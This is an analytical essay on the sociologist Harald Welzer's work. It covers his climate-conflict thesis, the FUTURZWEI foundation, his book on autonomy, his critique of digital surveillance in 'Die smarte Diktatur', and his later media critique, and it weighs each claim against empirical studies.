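The eleven leading researchers interviewed for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) had often disagreed in print, but they gave climate a small part among the causes of conflict. Their best estimates were that it had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as particularly influential. They were more worried about the future, and put the probability that climate change will substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13 percent with about 2°C of warming and 26 percent with about 4°C, assuming societies otherwise like today's.

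Drought, the trigger in Welzer's main case, seems to do most harm where war is already likely. *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini 2025) analyzed data for 1991 to 2015 across eight world regions and tested dozens of social and political conditions that might make drought more dangerous. Only a place's existing risk of conflict consistently changed how drought affected the intensity of fighting, and drought's overall role was limited. A 2026 study of more than 500 outbreaks of conflict since 1950 suggests a somewhat larger role for drought. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, the risk of conflict rises in El Niño years mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier.

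The evidence is weaker for the step from flight to violence. Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues reviewed 20 statistical studies in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (2026) and found no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict in either direction. Under some conditions, migration raised the risk of conflict where people arrived, but it could also lower the risk in the places they had left. In *Klimakriege*, Welzer writes at length about the first possibility but says little about the second.

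Policy can weaken the link too. Burke and colleagues report that bad monsoons led to less rebel violence in India after the state guaranteed rural employment than before, and that poor rainfall caused less conflict in Indonesia where farmers had irrigation. In the Sahel, clashes between farmers and herders after poor rains were less frequent where herders had better representation in the national government. This result bears closely on Darfur and supports de Waal.

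None of this refutes Welzer's warning about a much hotter world, because estimates from past weather cannot settle what happens at 4°C. Mach and colleagues expect that there may be no institutions able to handle large new migrations. The studies also don't test his claim about rich countries, because they count deaths in armed conflict and not people who drown off a guarded coast. European governments tightened their borders after more than a million people arrived in 2015. But many were fleeing the war in Syria, so this supports Welzer's view of how Europe treats refugees more than his view of why they come.

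Welzer's method still has a weakness, because he judges the future from cases in which violence broke out, and this selection makes violence look like the normal response to a crisis. Mach and colleagues find a similar bias in their own field, which has paid too little attention to places that stayed peaceful under the same stress.

### From diagnosis to democratic change

*Klimakriege* has two endings. One chapter considers how a society could give up limitless growth without its members feeling they were making a sacrifice, and Welzer advises optimists to stop reading there. In the next, he says he expects climate change to end the Enlightenment and its idea of freedom, but adds that "some books one writes in the hope of being proved wrong." Fisher found the pessimism one-sided. She objected that he left out the social movements and cities already acting on climate change, and that money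 for adaptation might help prevent the violence he foresaw.

Over the next few years Welzer worked on the hopeful ending, mostly with the political scientist Claus Leggewie, the director of the KWI in Essen. The institute set up its climate and culture program in 2008. In an essay for the institute's report, the two sum up the program's premise as "Klimawandel bedeutet Kulturwandel" (climate change means cultural change). Natural scientists can explain why the planet is warming, but the consequences affect people through their habits, institutions and expectations, which the social sciences and humanities study.

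Several projects applied Welzer's older concepts to this field. One compared how people remembered disasters in Germany, Ghana, the United States and Chile, assuming that a flood means something different where people expect floods. Another, which he led from 2008 to 2012, tried to measure shifting baselines by interviewing people in Germany, China, Switzerland and the United States about how their surroundings had changed. The problem with such interviews, which he knew from the family study, is that people's memories of their earlier surroundings may also have changed.

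*Das Ende der Welt, wie wir sie kannten* ("The End of the World as We Knew It", 2009), which Welzer wrote with Leggewie, brought the argument to a wide public. Its subtitle names its subjects as climate, the future and the chances of democracy. After *Klimakriege*, which had examined what frightened societies might do to others, this book turns to what citizens could do for themselves. Leggewie and Welzer argue that technology and markets will not be enough, and that people must take part in deciding how to live with less energy and fewer goods. They therefore treat democracy as the means of change, whereas *Klimakriege* had treated it mainly as something that could be lost.

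In the essay for the institute, Welzer and Leggewie also wrote that the threat to the planet gives scientists a responsibility to help reduce the damage, and they wanted social scientists to actively accompany social learning. They described research that drives change as a parallel to research that studies it. Welzer's view had hardened by the time of his interview with Mey ten years later, when he insisted on keeping the two apart.

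### FUTURZWEI and the spread of examples

In 2012 Welzer moved the practical work into a foundation, FUTURZWEI. Its name comes from *Futur zwei*, the German future perfect tense ("we will have done it"). The foundation invites people to imagine looking back from a livable future and ask what they will have done to get there.

The idea grew out of Welzer's memory research. According to a brochure from the Kulturwissenschaftliches Institut Essen, remembering also involves expectations, including how people want later generations to remember them. In the family study, grandchildren made their grandparents' past sound better than it was. FUTURZWEI asks today's adults, as future grandparents, to act now so that nobody will have to improve their past for them.

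The foundation looks for people, companies and initiatives that already live or do business differently, and has published their stories online and in a series of almanacs, the *Zukunftsalmanach*. The magazine *taz FUTURZWEI*, which Welzer still edits, is more political. taz describes it as a magazine for the future and politics, and as "the magazine for solutions".

*Selbst denken* (2013) sets out the theory behind this. Welzer argues that knowledge about the climate rarely changes what people do, since consumption is built into their routines, their surroundings and their idea of a normal life. Warnings of disaster only add to that knowledge. In his view, people need to see that another practice works and to use whatever room for maneuver they have in their own job or town. He thinks a minority of three to five percent can set off far-reaching change, provided its members come from every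 part of society. This is consistent with situational explanation, because a neighbor who lives differently becomes part of everyone else's situation. The percentage is much less certain, since small minorities preceded many successful changes but were also behind many failed attempts.

Welzer had begun to study this problem before he started the foundation. From 2010 he and Andreas Ernst of the University of Kassel led a project called SPREAD to explain why some local initiatives catch on and others fail. Its main case at the KWI was the power company Elektrizitätswerke Schönau, whose history is a good example of the stories FUTURZWEI tells. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, parents in the small Black Forest town of Schönau formed a group against nuclear power. They campaigned to take over the local grid, won two referendums and began running it in 1997. Their company has since become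 one of Germany's large suppliers of green electricity.

Schönau shows that a local example can grow, but the company could sell power to customers across Germany only because a 1998 law opened the electricity market. Readers who hear only about the determined parents will overestimate what determination can achieve. Collections of successes generally encourage this mistake because they leave out the groups that tried equally hard and gave up. SPREAD's plan to study success and failure together, using interviews, surveys and computer simulations, was the better way to find out what makes an example spread.

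The most common objection to this kind of work is that private initiative cannot replace policy. A household that saves electricity does not close a coal plant, and people with little money or time have few alternatives to choose from. In the essay with Leggewie, Welzer argues that private initiative and policy depend on each other. A broad transformation needs politically aware consumers and citizens who have a say in new infrastructure, as well as cooperation between states on an unusual scale. On this view, examples help policy by showing voters and politicians that an alternative exists.

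That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the harder part of the work to governments. Explaining behaviour by people's situations also suggests that governments matter, since laws, prices and railway lines change the situation even of people who have never heard of FUTURZWEI. A KWI project on climate protection in Cologne, which Leggewie led with Bernd Sommer, started from the related observation that people who give no thought to the environment, such as thrifty pensioners, often do it very little harm.

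## The turn to digital surveillance and the "smart dictatorship"

Welzer came to digital surveillance through research on people whom others had hidden from the Nazis. He had met some of these survivors, and it occurred to him that none of them would have a chance today, because the authorities would know everything about them in advance. He recalled this in a conversation with Stefan Brink, then data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, published in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Vom Follower zum mündigen Bürger* (2021). The idea became the starting point of *Die smarte Diktatur* (2016). A year earlier, in a book on autonomy, he had asked what enables people to resist pressure.

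### Autonomy and conformity

*Autonomie* ("Autonomy", 2015), which Welzer wrote with the philosopher Michael Pauen, defines autonomy as the ability to act on one's own decisions despite resistance. Its introduction, available from the library lending service Onleihe (2016), describes people who seem to have this ability. One is Heini Staudinger, an Austrian shoe manufacturer who borrowed money for a warehouse from his customers at 4 percent interest. The financial regulator regarded this as illegal banking and threatened him with prison. He replied that he would finally get around to reading. When Staudinger noticed that the owner of Red Bull could deduct a Formula 1 team from his taxes as marketing, he founded "Formula Z", in which toddlers raced toy cars, and used the tax saving to pay the single mothers in his company more.

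Other cases are harder to classify. Ina K. risked her life to save someone else, but would call this a matter of course, which makes it a kind of conformity. Sarah O. rejected the life others had planned for her, but then submitted to a repressive regime. *Autonomie als Eigenschaft?* (Achtelik, 2016) objects that Pauen and Welzer never explain how people can tell whether their own decisions are autonomous or conformist. Achtelik thinks they are too quick to treat egg freezing and prenatal testing as conformity, when feminists have argued for decades about the wishes and social expectations involved. Her objection also applies to the next book, which needs a way to distinguish free choice from surrender.

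Part of the book deals with conformity experiments and the authors' own research on how much room for maneuver people have. In the classic conformity experiment, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about a third of such trials, and in far fewer when one other person gave the right answer. Such results help explain how a crowd forms online, but are much less useful for understanding someone who sits alone and installs an app because it is convenient.

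According to the publisher's description of *Autonomie* on BookBeat, effective countermeasures can exist only at the social level. Achtelik finds, however, that the book's closing rules for defending autonomy are all addressed to individuals, even though it is the conditions that need to change. Welzer could have made this objection himself, since he holds that conduct depends mostly on situations.

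He came closer to reconciling the two in the interview *Man muss sich angegriffen fühlen* (2017). He said that people who resist can see room for action where others see none, and that schools should teach children to look for it. In the police battalion described in *Täter*, the commander's offer was open to all the men, but only a few treated it as a real option. Autonomy in this sense is a way of reading a situation that people can learn without having an unusual character.

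### The argument of *Die smarte Diktatur*

Welzer's argument starts from privacy, which he calls the central obstacle to establishing total rule, in a sentence Meixner quotes in *Total vernetzt*. He explained to Brink that citizens can form alliances or plan a campaign only if their opponents do not learn of every idea immediately. Dictatorships have therefore always tried to abolish privacy, and had to employ secret police and informers to do it.

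Much of this surveillance now happens through consumption. People who search, shop or wear a fitness tracker leave records of what they want and where they go. In Welzer's account, Google's decisive discovery was that its users supplied far more than the company gave them, and that it could sell access to what they supplied. According to *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (Hesse, 2020), Welzer's book compares the result to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every cell, except that the inmates now provide the information themselves.

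Data add to the power that capital already gives. In *Die smarte Diktatur*, Welzer calls the emerging order "neo-feudalism". The market now assigns people their place, as God did in the old feudalism, and the weak have simply had bad luck. Those who gain from this wear no uniforms and say in a friendly way that they want to improve the world. He compares them to guests at a party whom everyone assumes somebody else invited.

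People accept the arrangement because it is convenient. They voluntarily hand their decisions to companies and devices, which Welzer calls self-disempowerment (*Selbstentmündigung*). He draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued in 1941 that freedom is also a burden and that many people are glad to be rid of it. For example, someone whose watch measures his sleep no longer has to judge for himself how well he slept. Welzer thinks that many small conveniences like this, together with shifting baselines, can change how people see themselves without their noticing.

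Welzer also links this consumption to the environment. Cheap goods require cheap raw materials and labor, and he argues that exploiting them leads to inequality, conflict and terrorism. States respond with more surveillance, companies use the data to sell more goods, and the cycle repeats. The link between data and sales is fairly solid, since targeted advertising exists to increase sales. The link between exploitation and terrorism is much weaker, and a state may extend surveillance for many other reasons. Brigitte Ecker's review *Harald Welzer* (2017), in the journal of the Austrian librarians' association, complains that he ranges far too widely when he turns to the environment and the Third World.

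Some of the pressure Welzer describes comes from ordinary people rather than companies or states. In 2013 Justine Sacco, a communications executive, posted a tasteless joke about AIDS and Africa before an eleven-hour flight to Cape Town. While she slept, Twitter users around the world denounced her and followed her flight, and somebody went to the airport to photograph her. She lost her job. As with the small acts of exclusion in *Täter*, nobody had to order this. But people attacked Sacco for something she had written, and no law had marked her as an outcast beforehand.

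The book describes eight "transition zones" into totalitarian conditions, since there is no single day on which power is taken over. Its last chapter calls for resistance, urging readers to commit themselves to something and explaining how to disrupt the system by feeding it more data. Welzer has also defended cash and face-to-face conversation, which leave no record. Such tactics may protect the few people who use them consistently, but they will hardly affect a company with billions of users. Ecker wonders whether people would also have to give up online library catalogs and learning platforms. She points out that Amazon sells the book, although no author has to depend on Amazon.

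### Cioma Schönhaus and the possibility of hiding

Welzer dedicated the book to the memory of Cioma Schönhaus (1922–2015), a Jewish graphic artist from Berlin. After the Nazis deported his parents in 1942, Schönhaus went into hiding and forged identity papers for others, replacing the photographs and copying the official stamps by hand. In 1943 he escaped to Switzerland by bicycle. A policeman who stopped him could compare his face with the photograph, but had no quick way to check either against a central record. Surviving this way depended on secrecy and conspiracy, which Welzer argues are no longer possible.

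Even then, hiding usually failed. Historians estimate that about 1,700 of some 7,000 Jews who hid in Berlin survived. Administrative records were also dangerous long before computers. Dutch population registers listed people's religion, and the Germans murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. Historians give other reasons for this high figure too, but members of the Dutch resistance saw the danger of the records and attacked Amsterdam's registry in 1943. The case supports Welzer's point that data collected for harmless purposes can become deadly after a change of regime.

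States now have far better tools. In 2025 the technology outlet 404 Media reported that a data broker owned by large US airlines had sold passengers' travel records to the border authorities. It also reported that immigration officers were using a phone app to identify people by their faces. A forged card with a new photograph would do little against such an app. Even Ecker, who dislikes most of the book, agrees that the kind of gaps people found under Hitler and Stalin have become harder to find.

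The claim that nobody could hide is still too strong. Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, lived in Berlin under a false name for many years before police arrested her in February 2024. Some months earlier, a journalist had put old pictures of her into a commercial facial recognition service and found recent photographs from a Berlin capoeira club. Klette had managed to stay hidden in a city full of smartphones, but a stranger could easily have exposed her.

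But the police searching for Klette were bound by law, unlike the state Schönhaus hid from, which hunted a whole population. They could not simply search the internet for her face as the journalist did. Since February 2025 the European Union has also banned companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. A dictatorship could repeal such rules in a day and use whatever data it found. Welzer's claim is most convincing as a conditional: if a persecuting state inherited today's records and cameras, its victims would have a much smaller chance of escaping than they had under the Nazis.

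### Whether people surrender their data voluntarily

Welzer told Brink that people are adequately informed about what happens to their data. He said they know that an app is bad for them and download it anyway because they do not care. He therefore argues that more information will change little and that the state has to regulate.

Brink replied that he never hears this indifference from employees. People who suspect that a boss is reading their emails or tracking their company car complain at once, and often send his office the evidence. He described an employer who had analyzed messages among staff to see who was well connected and who was on the margins, then used the result to choose whom to dismiss. Welzer attributed the difference to the clearer power relation at work. Employees know they depend on their employer, whereas platform users ask what Google could possibly do to them.

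This is a good situational explanation, and it undermines the claim that people are indifferent to privacy. If the same person defends her data at work and gives them away at home, she has not lost the wish for privacy. Welzer's own small study of work during the pandemic complicates this explanation slightly, because his interviewees hardly mentioned surveillance. At most, some felt they were working more because someone might be watching. He suggested they may have had too little time to notice the problem.

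People's choices also depend heavily on how the options are presented. Since 2021 iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and according to industry figures most people refuse. In 2025 Germany's public health insurers set up electronic patient records for everyone who did not object, and only about 5 percent objected. People may trust insurers more than advertisers, so the cases are not strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that many people accept whatever requires no action, which does not mean they want to give up control.

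The book's reviewers also give reasons, perhaps unintentionally, to doubt the word "voluntary". Hesse puts it in quotation marks and notes that people who receive political advertising based on their Facebook "likes" have no idea where it comes from. Ecker writes that users often have to provide their data. Austrian law does not require anyone to own a computer, but banks charge high fees for handling things the old way. "Self-disempowerment" therefore describes the outcome better than the motive. The term attributes the decision to the individual, whereas Welzer in his earlier work would have looked first at how companies had arranged the situation.

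### Whether "dictatorship" is the right word

A company can influence what people see and buy, but it cannot imprison them for voting against it. In countries with elections and independent courts, citizens can also change the rules it operates under. In 2023, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's rules for automated police analysis of stored data. On this view, using the word "dictatorship" confuses commercial influence with political rule and makes real dictatorships look less serious. Ecker adds that subtle pressure inside democracies existed before computers and does not depend on them.

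Parts of Welzer's work support the objection. In *Die smarte Diktatur*, he recalls a car accident in his last year at school, when an angry taxi passenger insulted him and his left-wing friends. A policeman ordered the man back into his taxi and threatened him with a complaint. Welzer concludes that freedom depends on institutions that protect citizens from arbitrary treatment. In *Man muss sich angegriffen fühlen*, he dismisses talk of "courageous citizens" in Germany, arguing that people need courage in authoritarian societies, not in open ones. This view is hard to reconcile with the belief that a dictatorship is already in place.

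Welzer argues in the book that democracy can dissolve "within the framework of democracy", a phrase quoted by Hesse, a computer scientist in Munich. Elections and courts may continue while the privacy and judgment that give them meaning disappear. This is possible in principle, but Welzer would need to show that citizens have become less able to remove a government or win a case against it, and evidence that companies know a great deal about people does not show this. Hesse adopts most of the diagnosis without testing it. He proposes remedies that include duties of care for platforms, breaking up monopolies and more education in critical thinking, but most of them require a democratic state that still works.

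By 2021 Welzer had partly retreated. He told Brink that the book had not always argued with much nuance because he had wanted to make clear what could happen. He would no longer put it so dramatically, he said, and was far from saying that Germany was a totalitarian society. This weaker claim is easier to defend. Citizens still cannot find out what others know about them, a problem that Germany's Constitutional Court identified as a threat to freedom in its 1983 census ruling. Security agencies add to this problem, and Welzer cited the German authorities' purchase of the spyware Pegasus soon after its use against politicians had become a scandal.

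### Colonizers, data ownership and artificial intelligence

In about 2019, Welzer tried a different comparison in *Digitalisation as the Colonialisation of Our Living Environment*, likening technology companies to colonial powers that promised salvation, never asked the natives whether they wanted it, and persuaded them that they were inferior. In his account, people today are likewise told that their bodies, schools and cities are deficient and need "optimization". The comparison shows how companies can present their own plans as progress, but it ignores the violence colonial rulers used to keep power, which Welzer had described at length in *Klimakriege* in the case of the Herero.

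The essay also contains his fullest statement on artificial intelligence. Welzer sees the term as another example of people describing themselves in terms of their machines, as when they began to say that the brain works like a computer. He argues that human problems are "non-trivial" because people interpret what happens to them, so the same cause can have different effects. This is also the basic idea behind the frame of reference. His criticism of "if-then" logic, however, applies better to programs with fixed rules than to machine learning, which already worked with probabilities and context by 2019.

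His example of where digital control leads is China, which he expected to have a system of "perfect behavioural monitoring" by 2020. The Chinese state does watch its citizens closely and punish dissent, but it has a patchwork of blacklists, local trials and rules that apply largely to companies, rather than the single national score that many Western writers, including Hesse, described.

In 2020 Welzer helped found the council for digital ecology (*Rat für digitale Ökologie*) in connection with FUTURZWEI, and he is its spokesperson. Its members come from computing, media studies, economics and the social sciences. They treat digital technology as an ecosystem because it affects every area of life at once, and they publish position papers to make it a political issue. The council addresses lawmakers as well as individuals, which corrects the emphasis on individuals in *Autonomie*.

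In the talk with Brink, Welzer mainly proposed that people should own the data that describe them. Companies could then no longer simply take the data, and trustees might manage health data in the public interest. When a moderator asked whether only the rich would be able to afford privacy, Welzer doubted that people should be able to sell their data at all and compared data to air. Ruling out sales would prevent a market in privacy, but it would make his proposal closer to a right that nobody can give up than to ownership in the usual sense. He did not work out how this would function.

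He also denied being hostile to the technology. He said that a program that detects tumors works much like one that recognizes faces, and that a free society can welcome the first and reject the second. He favored software that organizes on-demand buses over self-driving cars. When Brink defended an employee's right to keep his vaccination status private, Welzer leaned toward an exception during a pandemic. These views differ greatly from the "analogue good, digital bad" attitude that Ecker had found in the book.

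### *Die vierte Gewalt*

In 2021 Welzer still praised what he called "direct media". His example of a mature citizen was Rezo, a YouTuber whose videos had put established politicians on the defensive. *Die vierte Gewalt* ("The Fourth Estate", 2022), which he wrote with the philosopher Richard David Precht, takes a darker view. Precht and Welzer argue that journalists in Germany's leading media watch one another and Twitter and adjust their opinions accordingly, without any government having to steer them. Their main example is coverage of the war in Ukraine, in which they thought the press had pushed for sending heavy weapons although the public was divided.

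This applies Welzer's theory of conformity to newsrooms. He also had a stake in the dispute, because he had signed an open letter in April 2022 urging Chancellor Olaf Scholz not to send such weapons.

The media researcher Marcus Maurer and colleagues tested part of the claim by analyzing how eight leading news outlets covered the first three months of the war. Most presented deliveries of heavy weapons as sensible, which supports Precht and Welzer. But *Der Spiegel* was an exception, and coverage of the German government was often critical. Welzer and the data analyst Leo Keller later published a larger count of articles and tweets, which they saw as confirming the book.

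Neither analysis can settle the claim about Twitter, because similar articles do not show why journalists wrote them. The journalists may have copied one another or reached the same view of an invasion independently. To find out which, researchers would have to track how opinions spread between particular journalists over time, or observe editors at work. Precht and Welzer also treat the gap between press and public opinion as a fault in itself, though a commentator's job is to argue for a view, whether or not most of the public shares it.

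Welzer's concern in 2026 is closer to that of *Autonomie*. According to Digital X's *FUTURZWEI. Stiftung Zukunftsfähigkeit*, he asks whether democracy is losing citizens who can make informed judgments, and finds the question more urgent because of research on digital media and young people's brains. Such research could show that heavy use harms attention or learning. Researchers would have to study what those young people later read, discuss and vote for to learn whether it also makes them worse citizens.
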